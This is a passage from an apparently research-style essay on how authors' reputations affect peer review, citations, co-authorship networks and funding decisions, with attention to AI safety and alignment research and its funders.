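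Another change at ICLR had a clearer effect on acceptances. In 2020 the conference replaced its ten-point rating scale with one that had only four possible scores. Before the change, a paper's chance of acceptance fell by about 3 percentage points for every ten percentiles lower its authors ranked by citations. Afterwards it fell by just under 2 points. A coarser scale may give reviewers less room to raise a score slightly for an author they admire, but this comparison is also between different years.

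At ICLR, area chairs (senior organisers) read the reviews and make the final decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference with textual data*, studied 5,313 borderline submissions from 2017 to 2022, matching papers from high-ranking institutions with similar papers from elsewhere. The papers from high-ranking institutions had slightly lower odds of acceptance, 0.82 times those of their matches (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). One possible explanation is that reviewers recognised some of the authors and scored them generously, and area chairs partly corrected for this. The evidence is too weak to settle this, but it is a reason not to assume that biased scores lead to biased acceptance decisions.

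Chen and colleagues also summarise a much larger natural experiment by Smirnova and co-authors, which covered 156,015 submissions to 57 journals in the physical sciences. When the publisher encouraged authors to hide their names, positive reviews for low-prestige authors rose by 2.4% and acceptances by 5.6%, while high-prestige authors did slightly worse. These changes are modest, but the publisher did not require authors to hide their names.

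### One text, different names

Sending reviewers the same text under different names avoids the need to measure its quality. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) did this with an unpublished finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institution who had 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The cleanest comparison uses 313 reports from people who accepted an invitation that named no author, then received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

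| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Replacing Inoua's name with Smith's cut the rejection rate by 42 percentage points. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher ratings on every aspect they had to assess, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. They were unlikely to be flattering Smith, because he would not learn who had written the reports. Huber and colleagues think that reviewers who knew Smith's earlier work assumed this paper was good too.

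The experiment used only one manuscript and one pair of authors, who were also among the experimenters. Few researchers are as eminent as Smith, so a more typical pair of names would probably produce a smaller gap. As the research column *Pandora's Box* (2023) points out, Smith's name is recognisably American and the name of Inoua, a citizen of Niger, is not, so racial bias may also have contributed.

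Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) got very different results when they varied authors' affiliations in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. They asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract. Everyone in a discipline read the same text, attributed to a high-status American university, a lower-status American university or a lower-status university in another country. Pooling the disciplines, they could rule out differences larger than about 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20. Only two of 36 separate comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those favoured the lower-status university.

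The two experiments don't contradict each other. Huber and colleagues kept the institution fixed and varied the named author, and reviewers can infer far more about a paper from a Nobel laureate's name than from a university's. Their reviewers were also judging a full manuscript for a real journal. Nielsen and colleagues had participants rate an abstract in a survey with no consequences, and they accept that status might matter more in real reviews.

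Even in real reviews, the evidence that a university's name affects judgments is mixed, and it is weaker than the evidence for an effect of personal fame. Tomkins and colleagues found an advantage for top universities, but they also describe an earlier experiment in which the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked institutions each did about equally well under both systems, while authors at middling institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were.

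### Attention before judgement

Everyone in the survey by Nielsen and colleagues had to read the abstract. Readers can normally skip it, and a name may have most of its effect on whether they choose to read. Among researchers who answered the invitation from Huber and colleagues, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Compared with naming nobody, the increase for Smith was statistically significant, but the decrease for Inoua was not.

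The few reviewers who agreed to review the paper despite seeing Inoua's name judged it more mildly than those who accepted an anonymous invitation. This partly offset the penalty, and overall Inoua did not do significantly worse under single-blind than double-blind review. Readers who choose an unknown author may already be interested in the topic or inclined to be generous. If the same holds for blog posts and grant proposals, kind comments on a newcomer's work would be a poor guide to how a wider audience would receive it.

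At the WSDM conference, reviewers who could see authors' names bid to review 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who could not see them. With names visible, the odds of a bid were 13% higher for papers from top universities, 17% higher for those from top companies and 7% higher for those by famous authors, though the last difference could be due to chance. *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (Tomkins and Heavlin, 2017) suggests that hiding the names made reviewers engage more with the submissions.

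The Internet Engineering Task Force, the overloaded standards body, is a closer parallel to research posted on a forum. Its emails announcing new proposals sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al". Simcoe and Waguespack used this accident to compare what happened to proposals from high-status and low-status authors when the names were visible and when they were hidden. The names explained up to two thirds of the gap in publication between the two groups. The effect disappeared among proposals that had already passed a screening and received more attention. People there apparently used names to decide what to read, but were little influenced by them once they were reading closely.

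Newcomers may suffer most from this kind of filtering. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer-science conferences and found that newcomers wrote a smaller share of a conference's papers where reviewers could see names, after accounting for the conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences choose their own review systems, and one that wants newcomers may both hide names and recruit newcomers in other ways.

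The reputation of someone who shares a paper can also bring it readers. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two people, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly share new machine-learning papers with large audiences on the social network X. They paired each shared paper with one that neither had shared, from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and by similarly prominent authors. The papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

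The influencers may be good at picking papers that people will cite. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference review scores, which were available for 939 of 7,222 pairs. They found no significant difference in scores between shared and unshared papers. They then used the scores to correct for hidden differences in quality. Before the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to have above-median citations. If shared papers were, for example, 3 points more likely to have above-median review scores, the researchers would attribute 3 of the 19 points to quality and the other 16 to sharing. The actual corrected estimates were all smaller than the uncorrected ones but still above zero.

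This calculation supports a causal claim only under five assumptions:

- The measured and hidden factors in the model include everything that affects both sharing and citations.
- Every paper had some chance of being shared and some chance of being passed over.
- The citations on record are those that follow from the paper's actual treatment, shared or unshared.
- Sharing does not affect review scores.
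- Hidden factors distort citations and review scores by the same amount.

The last assumption is the hardest to believe. A paper that releases a useful tool might attract hundreds of citations while impressing reviewers only slightly, and an influencer looking for papers of wide interest would probably share it, so the correction would remove too little. The fourth assumption is also doubtful, because the influencers shared half of their papers within a day of posting, and reviewers may have seen the influencers' posts. If those posts raised review scores, the correction would remove too much.

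A randomised experiment gives more reason to doubt that promotion on Twitter increases citations. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2023) had well-followed life scientists select five articles at a time from the same month's issue of a journal and tweet about one of them, chosen at random. They tweeted about roughly 110 articles from 11 journals. Downloads immediately rose to between 2.6 and 3.9 times those of the other articles. After three years, the tweeted articles had 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, but neither difference was statistically significant. The sample was too small to exclude a modest benefit, and the result may not apply to machine learning, which moves faster and relies more on X than biology does. Still, getting a paper opened is evidently much easier than getting it cited,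 and selection probably explains some of the gap in medians between shared and unshared machine-learning papers.

### Awards and grants

Azoulay and colleagues studied appointments as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research. According to MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, they compared 3,636 pairs of papers and found that the appointment raised citations to papers already in print 12% above the expected level. The effect was brief.

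The rise in citations was nearly twice as large for papers in less prominent journals. It was also larger for recent papers, new areas of research, and winners who had been less well known. A paper in *Nature* gained little from its author's appointment because publication there was already a sign of quality. So reputation seems to matter more when readers have little else to judge a paper by. Alternatively, the institute may have picked people whose research was about to become important, which would also increase citations to their recent papers in new areas.

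Grants can have longer-lasting effects, but they bring money as well as status. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch programme that ranked recent PhDs and funded everyone above a cutoff. People just above and just below it had almost identical scores, so later differences should come from the grant. Within eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more funding than the narrow losers, not counting the original €250,000 grant. The winners were also more likely to become full professors: 28% did, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

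About 26% of the narrow winners later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Part of the gap arose because 59% of the winners applied for one, compared with 40% of the losers. These figures imply that about 44% of the winners who applied were successful, compared with 25% of the losers who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won a grant. By this rough calculation, discouragement or lack of opportunity accounts for about a third of the gap.

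The other two thirds could come from the prestige of the first grant. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the money led to more publications or citations, which supports this explanation. But the grant may also have given people time to write better proposals, and those who applied again were not a random sample of either group.

A larger study suggests that prestige has a smaller effect. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) examined 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers later received funding, a gap that could be due to chance. In a statistical model of all applicants, earlier funding made people more likely to apply again but did not consistently improve their review scores. Much of what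 looks like a funder's preference for past winners may therefore come from losers giving up. Funders could address this by encouraging promising rejected applicants to try again.

### How far the results apply to alignment

None of these experiments tested proposals for alignment research, but the conditions under which names mattered most are common in alignment. Much of the work appears under the author's name on forums that have more posts than anyone can read, and funders seldom judge grants blind. The quality of alignment work is also hard to establish, and the effect of the Howard Hughes appointment was largest where quality was uncertain.

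Close reading might reduce the effect of a known name, since a grant officer who spends a week on a proposal is better placed to judge it than an engineer scanning a list of emails. However, reviewers in the Nobel laureate experiment had the full manuscript and still reached very different verdicts depending on which author was named. The internet engineers could draw on a community that knew what a working standard looked like, while reviewers of a theoretical paper about future AI systems have less to check it against and may rely on the author's reputation even after reading it closely.

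A researcher's name may also be a more legitimate guide to quality in alignment than in these experiments. Funders often back a person to explore a question for a year or more, so they must judge whether that person is likely to do it well. Bol and colleagues make the same point about personal grants in general, where reviewers are explicitly told to consider the applicant's past achievements. A higher score for a known researcher would be a mistake only if it exceeded what their record justified, and none of the experiments measured that.

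The results apply more directly to alignment papers at conferences such as ICLR. Double-blind review should limit the influence of names there, except when reviewers have already seen the paper online. That limit ends after the decision, because readers can see the authors when they choose what to cite. Double-blind review also doesn't cover an agenda's other sources of support, including hiring and grants.

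An alignment funder could run its own experiment by hiding applicants' names from a random half of its evaluators during the first round. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference between Smith's name and no name, at the usual significance level, it would need about 56 evaluations from each half. Detecting a shift from 50% to 62% approval, in line with the result for famous authors at WSDM, would take about 270 from each half, or 27 evaluators reading ten proposals each. The funder would need more evaluators if some were consistently harsher than others.

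Recruiting them might be easier than keeping the authors' identities secret. Tomkins and colleagues cite research by Hill and Provost in which software identified an anonymous paper's author 40 to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. In an agenda with a few dozen researchers, a human expert might identify authors just as often. Anonymity would then fail most often for the best-known applicants, and the experiment would underestimate how much their names help them.

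## Citation and co-authorship records

Unlike the experiments on peer review, citation and co-authorship records cover alignment research directly. However, the names on the papers were not randomly assigned, so reputation remains confounded with quality.

A citation shows that one author mentioned another's work, but not why. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify about 64,000 citing passages from papers at three language-processing conferences. About 60% of the passages merely mentioned the earlier work, 21% used it as support, and 19% contrasted with it or criticised it. A paper can therefore collect hundreds of citations as background reading, or as a method that others are trying to beat.

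Citations also follow personal ties. Among citations where Liu and colleagues could trace links between authors, 7 to 10% went to the citing authors' own work or a direct collaborator's, and the share was highest for supportive citations. A large research group can thus raise its citation count without persuading outsiders. When six language models were asked to fill in missing citations, they rarely chose the authors' collaborators. They tended to choose older papers, and their choices for supportive citations were more highly cited than the human authors' choices. If authors let such models suggest references, citation counts may depend less on personal ties and more on how well known a paper already is.

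Co-authorship is better evidence than citation that two people have worked together, but it misses anyone who influences others only through their writing. Large teams also dominate the records, because a paper with three authors creates three links between people, while one with 30 creates 435.

Citation and co-authorship records don't show whether anyone has checked a result. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. This is only weak evidence that checking is rare, because the sample is tiny and a new paper usually can't cite a replication of its own results.

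### What counts as safety research

Every count of safety research depends on how "safety research" is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, wrote its own definition because it found no widely accepted standard, according to its *How we define AI safety tools*.

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for work published up to 2019 and found rapid growth after 2015. They warned that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only on preprint servers or in blogs and their comments, which made people more likely to reinvent existing ideas. When another group posted its *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* on a forum, a reader pointed out that selecting papers by their authors' motives might favour certain organisations. Reputation can in this way affect which papers are included in citation counts.

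Silva and Oduro (2026) give the most detailed recent count by agenda in *Whose Safety?*. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, using a definition of safety focused on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of all accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The table gives some of the main topics.

| Topic | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers |
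|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |

There are about 70 times as many conference papers on interpretability as on dangerous-capability evaluations. Yet Gavin's 2023 index listed similar numbers of staff working on evaluations and on the more ambitious forms of mechanistic interpretability. The difference is partly because the conference count includes all kinds of interpretability but leaves out preprints, workshops, company reports and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, all natural places to publish an evaluation. Since evaluations also have more government backing than the other agendas, the number of conference papers is a poor measure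 of uptake outside universities.

Shares can also be misleading. The number of agent foundations papers went from about six in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the rest of the field grew much faster.

These are counts of papers, and an agenda can have many papers that nobody cites. For safety research as a whole, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives a mean of 28 citations per article, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A few very highly cited papers can produce such a gap, so it is weak evidence about the typical paper. ETO breaks its figures down by country and organisation, which doesn't show whether an agenda's citations depend on a few famous authors.

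Citations in policy documents would come closer to measuring government uptake. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) describes Overton, an index launched in 2019 that links policy documents to the research they cite. Researchers already use it to assess how visible individual academics are to the people who write policy documents. No one seems to have published a similar assessment for alignment agendas.

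### Who works with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used co-authorship to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination by existing systems. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. A search for 216 keywords reduced these to 11,831, and a language model then removed papers whose main contribution was in neither field, which left 6,442.

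The second filter was necessary because the keywords caught many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers hand-labelled by Roytburg and Miller, the safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the non-safety papers. Two people later checked 120 of the language model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They labelled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. To keep the network manageable, they dropped anyone with only one paper, leaving 4,564 people.

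Their main measure was homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, which they calculated as the share of collaborations in which both people belonged to the same field. It was 73.5% for collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 68.2% for those that involved an ethics researcher, and 83.1% overall. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two fields counts in each field's figure but only once in the overall figure. For every 100 such collaborations, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so about 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, were within a single field.

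Just over half of the authors in the network had published both safety and ethics papers, so the 83.1% figure does not mean that most of them work in only one field. The homophily calculation has no separate category for these mixed authors. Leaving them out would have produced a homophily of 100%, because somebody with only safety papers cannot have co-authored one with somebody who has only ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each mixed author to one field, in which case the figure measures homophily by the field each author leans towards.

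Roytburg and Miller tested whether chance could explain the pattern by comparing the real network with two null models, which are partly randomised versions of the network. One shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors and left the collaborations unchanged. The other kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who they were. Homophily, the tendency to collaborate with authors who have the same label, was significantly higher in the real network than in either model.

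The comparison probably exaggerates the divide. Two people who write all their papers together will always get the same label, whatever the papers are about, and shuffling labels among authors removes this built-in agreement. A fairer test would shuffle the labels among the papers and then recalculate the authors' labels.

Roytburg and Miller also looked for people who connect the two fields. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then counted how many chains passed through the best-connected authors. The top 5% of authors, about 228 people, were on 88.1% of the chains. In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but their results table ranks authors rather than papers.

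Most of this concentration arises because a few people have very many collaborators, which is common in co-authorship networks. The figure was still 86.4% after shuffling the safety and ethics labels and 77.0% after rewiring the collaborations. The safety–ethics divide adds less than two percentage points to the figure for the same network with random labels.

Removing the best-connected authors made the two fields more separate. Homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8% without the top 100 authors, and to 90.7% without the top 400. Roytburg and Miller also report that the share of chains through the top 1% of authors fell from 58.0% to zero when the top 100 were removed. That drop is less dramatic than it seems, because the top 1% is only about 46 people and the share also fell to zero with shuffled labels.

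In the network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which suggests a mild divide. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were that close, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics.

Roytburg and Miller's study provides little evidence about alignment agendas in particular. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of the study's safety papers in their own data, and only 27.3% of these met their narrower definition. Most of the others dealt with general reliability or ordinary machine learning. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, partly because these had not been peer reviewed. They did not measure citations either, and two groups that never write papers together may still read and use each other's work.

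*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that citation and keyword analyses can reveal insular communities but cannot establish whether those communities' aims conflict. For studying reputation, citation and co-authorship networks are mainly useful for showing who is likely to know whom. A well-connected author may be famous, or may just run a large laboratory.

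### Company and university citations

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five AI companies with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, using a public database and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors was credited with half the paper and half its citations. The table covers all the generative AI papers, and its percentages are shares of the eleven institutions' combined total.

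| Institution | Share of papers | Share of citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (including Google) | 19.0% | 35.0% | 72 |
| OpenAI | 1.3% | 8.9% | 278 |
| Meta | 1.3% | 6.3% | 196 |
| Microsoft | 7.2% | 6.0% | 32 |
| Anthropic | 1.2% | 4.1% | 131 |
| Stanford | 16.2% | 9.9% | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 17.2% | 8.6% | 19 |
| University of Washington | 8.5% | 6.5% | 30 |
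| MIT | 11.9% | 6.2% | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 8.2% | 4.9% | 23 |
| New York University | 8.1% | 3.6% | 17 |

The companies produced 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the universities. The companies' safety work focused on alignment before release and on testing and evaluation. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion, where Strauss and colleagues think deployed systems pose high risks.

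A few papers greatly affect these figures. The citation data omit OpenAI's paper introducing InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Strauss and colleagues put the paper's citations at 13,000, and including it would raise OpenAI's total by 73%. The counting method also matters. Carnegie Mellon averages 19 citations per paper here but 90 in ETO's *AI safety*, which covers only safety articles and gives every institution full credit for a shared paper.

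Part of the gap between companies and universities may come from selection. OpenAI and Anthropic each have just over 60 papers in the data after the adjustment for authorship, while Carnegie Mellon has 878. A company or university department that publishes only its most important work will have a high average.

Topic doesn't seem to explain the rest. Strauss and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for whether a paper was about safety and, if so, which kind. Company papers had up to about a 9% chance of being among the 1% most cited, compared with below about 2% for university papers. But the regression did not control for the paper's age, the authors' earlier records or any measure of quality.

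Companies can also publish the first paper on a model that outsiders have never seen, and everyone who later uses the model has a reason to cite that paper. Such citations reflect usefulness, but not necessarily the quality of the research. Money may help in a similar way. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded papers at ten AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. This may be because funders paid for better equipment or picked stronger teams.

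Reputation probably contributes too, since reviewers at the WSDM conference favoured papers from top companies when they could see the authors' affiliations. But a famous corporate name is clearly not enough, because Microsoft averages 32 citations per paper, about the same as the University of Washington.

The size of the gap is another reason to doubt that reputation explains most of it. Companies average 78 citations per paper and universities 22. A Howard Hughes appointment raised citations to existing papers by about 12%, which would turn 22 citations into about 25. A move from obscurity to OpenAI might have a larger effect than an award to an established biologist, but it would have to be many times larger to explain most of the difference.

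### Isolating reputation in the records

A better analysis would compare papers that are alike in everything except their authors' reputations. *Twin Papers* (Sato, Yamada and Kashima, 2022) offers a way to find them by looking for pairs of papers that cite each other, which usually happens when two groups work on similar problems at the same time. Of the 87,396 pairs it found in computer science, 85% appeared in the same year or one year apart.

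Sato and colleagues tested the method by asking whether putting the word "learning" in a title increases citations, a question with an obvious answer. Across four conferences, papers with the word had about 10% more citations, because the word is common in machine learning, where papers get cited more anyway. When they compared papers within pairs, the difference almost disappeared.

Surprisingly, the earlier paper in a pair received about 12% fewer citations than the later one, perhaps because the later authors had taken more time over their work. Stein found the opposite for protein structures, but those teams had raced to an identical result. The paired papers here are only similar, so the later one can still add something. A priority claim in alignment may therefore be worth more when two groups find exactly the same result.

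To apply the method to alignment, an analyst could pair papers from the same agenda and the same few months, one by well-known authors and one by unknown authors. The analyst should measure reputation by the authors' citations before publication, so that the paper's own success can't affect the measure. When counting the citations each paper receives, the analyst should exclude those from the authors, their colleagues and their past collaborators.

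The analyst would also need to adjust for the venue, whether the authors released their code, and whether they had access to models that outsiders lacked. These adjustments can hide part of reputation's effect, because a famous laboratory may release code only because its reputation attracted the engineers to write it. Running the analysis with and without the adjustments would show how much of the advantage might come through such resources. To study the effect of an employer's name instead, the analyst would compare authors with similar citation records at more and less famous organisations.

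Comparing pairs misses the papers that well-known researchers ignored, because a pair exists only if the well-known authors cited the unknown ones. If their authors' obscurity hurt those papers most, the estimate would be too low.

The data would have to include forum posts, since some alignment ideas appear there first. If an unknown researcher posts an idea and a famous group publishes a paper on it a year later, a database that covers only papers would miss the post, and the famous group would get all the credit. Linking posts to later papers would show how often this happens and whether posts by well-known people are credited more often. It could also help test the complaint that interpretability researchers overlook earlier work.

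Studying researchers who change employers would allow a cleaner test, modeled on the Howard Hughes study. After a researcher joined a famous AI company, citations to their earlier papers might rise faster than citations to similar papers by people who did not move. The company's name would then be a plausible cause, if the citations were not already rising before the move.

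## Funding records and the reasons funders give

Funders often have to judge a research agenda before it has produced much citable work, so researchers' reputations may influence grants more than they influence citations. Some funders publish reasons for their choices, while authors rarely explain their citations. The funders' reasons can be hard to interpret. A funder who writes "This team has done excellent work" may have read the work closely or may have heard that other people admire it.

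### Who pays

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists the main funders outside the AI companies. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information. The figures cover AI safety in general, including policy work, so the totals for alignment research are smaller.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | $1,000M |
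| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | Not reported | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | $30M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | Not reported | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0 | $4M |

Coefficient mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Adding the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (about $10 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund (about $3 million) would barely change the totals. The Long-Term Future Fund has long supported individual researchers and has paid out more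 in the past.

Coefficient gave 74% of the 2025 money in the table. By a standard measure, funding that year was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 equally large funders. This number is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares. On the forecasts for 2026, it rises to 2.6 and Coefficient's share falls to 56%, even though its giving more than doubles.

The funders are less independent of each other than a list of their names suggests. For example, Moskovitz and Tallinn both put money into Lightcone Commons. Advice is probably more concentrated than money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient mentions dozens of other AI safety funders that Coefficient advises, some with billions of dollars to give. In funding records, a donor who follows Coefficient's advice appears to have judged the research independently.

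Small grants are spread more widely. Manifund, a platform for small public grants, made more grants than Coefficient with 1.5% of the money. Its grants averaged about $26,000, compared with $1.8 million at Coefficient. An unknown researcher who needs a few months' salary can therefore apply to several funders, while an organisation that wants to employ 20 people can apply to very few.

Companies also support outside research, sometimes with their own products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The suggested topics, such as safeguards that survive further training, concern models that anyone can download and modify. The company has released such models itself, which is enough to explain its preference without considering reputation.

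### What the grants pay for

AI safety funding differs widely between kinds of work, which totals don't show. One page of the grants database that Open Philanthropy kept before it became Coefficient lists 25 grants from around early 2025. The 24 with published amounts total $27.9 million. Sorting them by title and recipient gives a rough breakdown by kind of work.

| Purpose | Grants | Total | Share |
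|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 8 | $14.1M | 50% |
| Tracking AI progress and its effects | 2 | $7.7M | 28% |
| Technical safety research | 6 (one without an amount) | $3.9M | 14% |
| Training, bootcamps and prizes | 5 | $1.4M | 5% |
| Benchmarks and capability tests | 4 | $0.8M | 3% |

The largest technical grant on the page, $1.56 million, went to Timaeus, the singular learning theory group. It made up 40% of the page's technical funding, and Gavin's 2023 index lists about ten people working on that agenda. No grant on the page has mechanistic interpretability or debate in its title. A single page is too small a sample to show what Open Philanthropy preferred, but it shows that a small, highly mathematical agenda could win substantial support.

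Five of the 25 grants were for general support or operating costs, and they made up 39% of the money. A funder who makes such a grant trusts the organisation's future choices as well as its current plans. The grant titles don't show whether the funder reached that judgement by studying the organisation's work or by asking other people about it.

### Stated reasons

Funders' published criteria mix judgements of people with judgements of projects. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* quotes one set that, under "applicant fit", covers whether the applicant is the right person for the project, how competent they are, whether they can carry it out, what their references look like, and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. The last two depend directly on other people's opinions. A grant officer could judge the first three by examining the applicant's work or by relying on reputation.

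The AI Risk Mitigation Fund gives reasons that are less personal in *Our grantmaking process*. It considers what additional money would achieve and, like a venture capital firm, accepts a high risk of failure if success would be valuable enough. This should help unknown applicants with bold ideas. But someone still has to estimate how valuable success would be, and there is little to base that estimate on for research on future AI systems.

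Counting the reasons given in grant descriptions can understate the role of reputation. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group that also makes grants, describes an award to Nicholas Tomlin of UC Berkeley in purely technical terms on its page *Grantmaking*. The project is about explaining the decisions of AI systems in games such as chess and Go, where they already surpass people. Yet the programme considers only researchers "nominated by experts with a strong track record", because FAR.AI has little capacity to evaluate proposals. (It is unclear whether the experts or the researchers need the track record.) An analyst who read only the project description would not see that reputation had decided whose projects FAR.AI would consider.

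Readers who can't assess the research may treat a funder's detailed reasons, even technical ones, mainly as evidence about the character of the people involved. The Long-Term Future Fund published its reasons for a batch of grants in *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. One reader, who mainly supports work on present-day problems, thanked the fund for its plain language and took comfort in the thought that "good people are mostly funding good people".

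Coefficient appears to investigate grants more closely than most funders. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post had the impression that its staff spend a fair amount of time forming their own detailed views of each grant, and asked why the staff did not lower that standard instead of hiring. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, replied that grantmakers across the field already investigate less rigorously than they did a year earlier. If he is right, funders may be relying more on reputation as funding grows.

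Grants also become part of the recipient's reputation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and calls their support "a strong vote of confidence" in its research agenda. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the funders judged the agenda independently. Under the assumptions of the earlier cascade example, five independent favourable assessments would raise the chance that the agenda is good from 50% to 88%. If four of the funders followed the first, the chance would rise only to 60%. The announcement also leaves out any funders who considered FAR.AI and declined.

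### Invitations, open calls and regranting

According to the bulletin, Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications. Muehlhauser says his team identifies a gap, recruits a founder to fill it, and helps the new organisation start. The team had moved more staff to this work by May 2026 and closed an open call to make room for it.

A funder can invite only people it has heard of or can find. They need not be friends, and Muehlhauser writes that much of the success so far has come from people outside the team's immediate networks, though he gives no figures. When he named four colleagues to show that Coefficient hires grantmakers at the start of their careers, a reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are too few to establish a preference for those universities, and the reply is about grantmakers rather than grant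 recipients.

Open calls let researchers apply even if the funder does not know them. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research. It starred the funder's favourite topics and marked others as facing a high bar, so applicants could see some of the funder's technical preferences before the funder knew who they were. Such a list can still favour well-known agendas if reputation influenced which topics were starred. It also gives researchers a reason to move to a favoured topic or to describe their existing work in its terms.

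Perhaps few applicants have a good proposal ready. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent, ready projects it found. This is evidence against the idea that funders were ignoring much strong work by unknown people, but it is not conclusive, because the team may never have heard of those people.

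Regranting spreads funding decisions across more people. On Manifund, individual regrantors make their own choices, everything is public, and a grant can take only days. A researcher Coefficient has never heard of needs to convince just one regrantor. Reputation still matters, because the platform has to choose its regrantors and they are likely to hear first from people they know.

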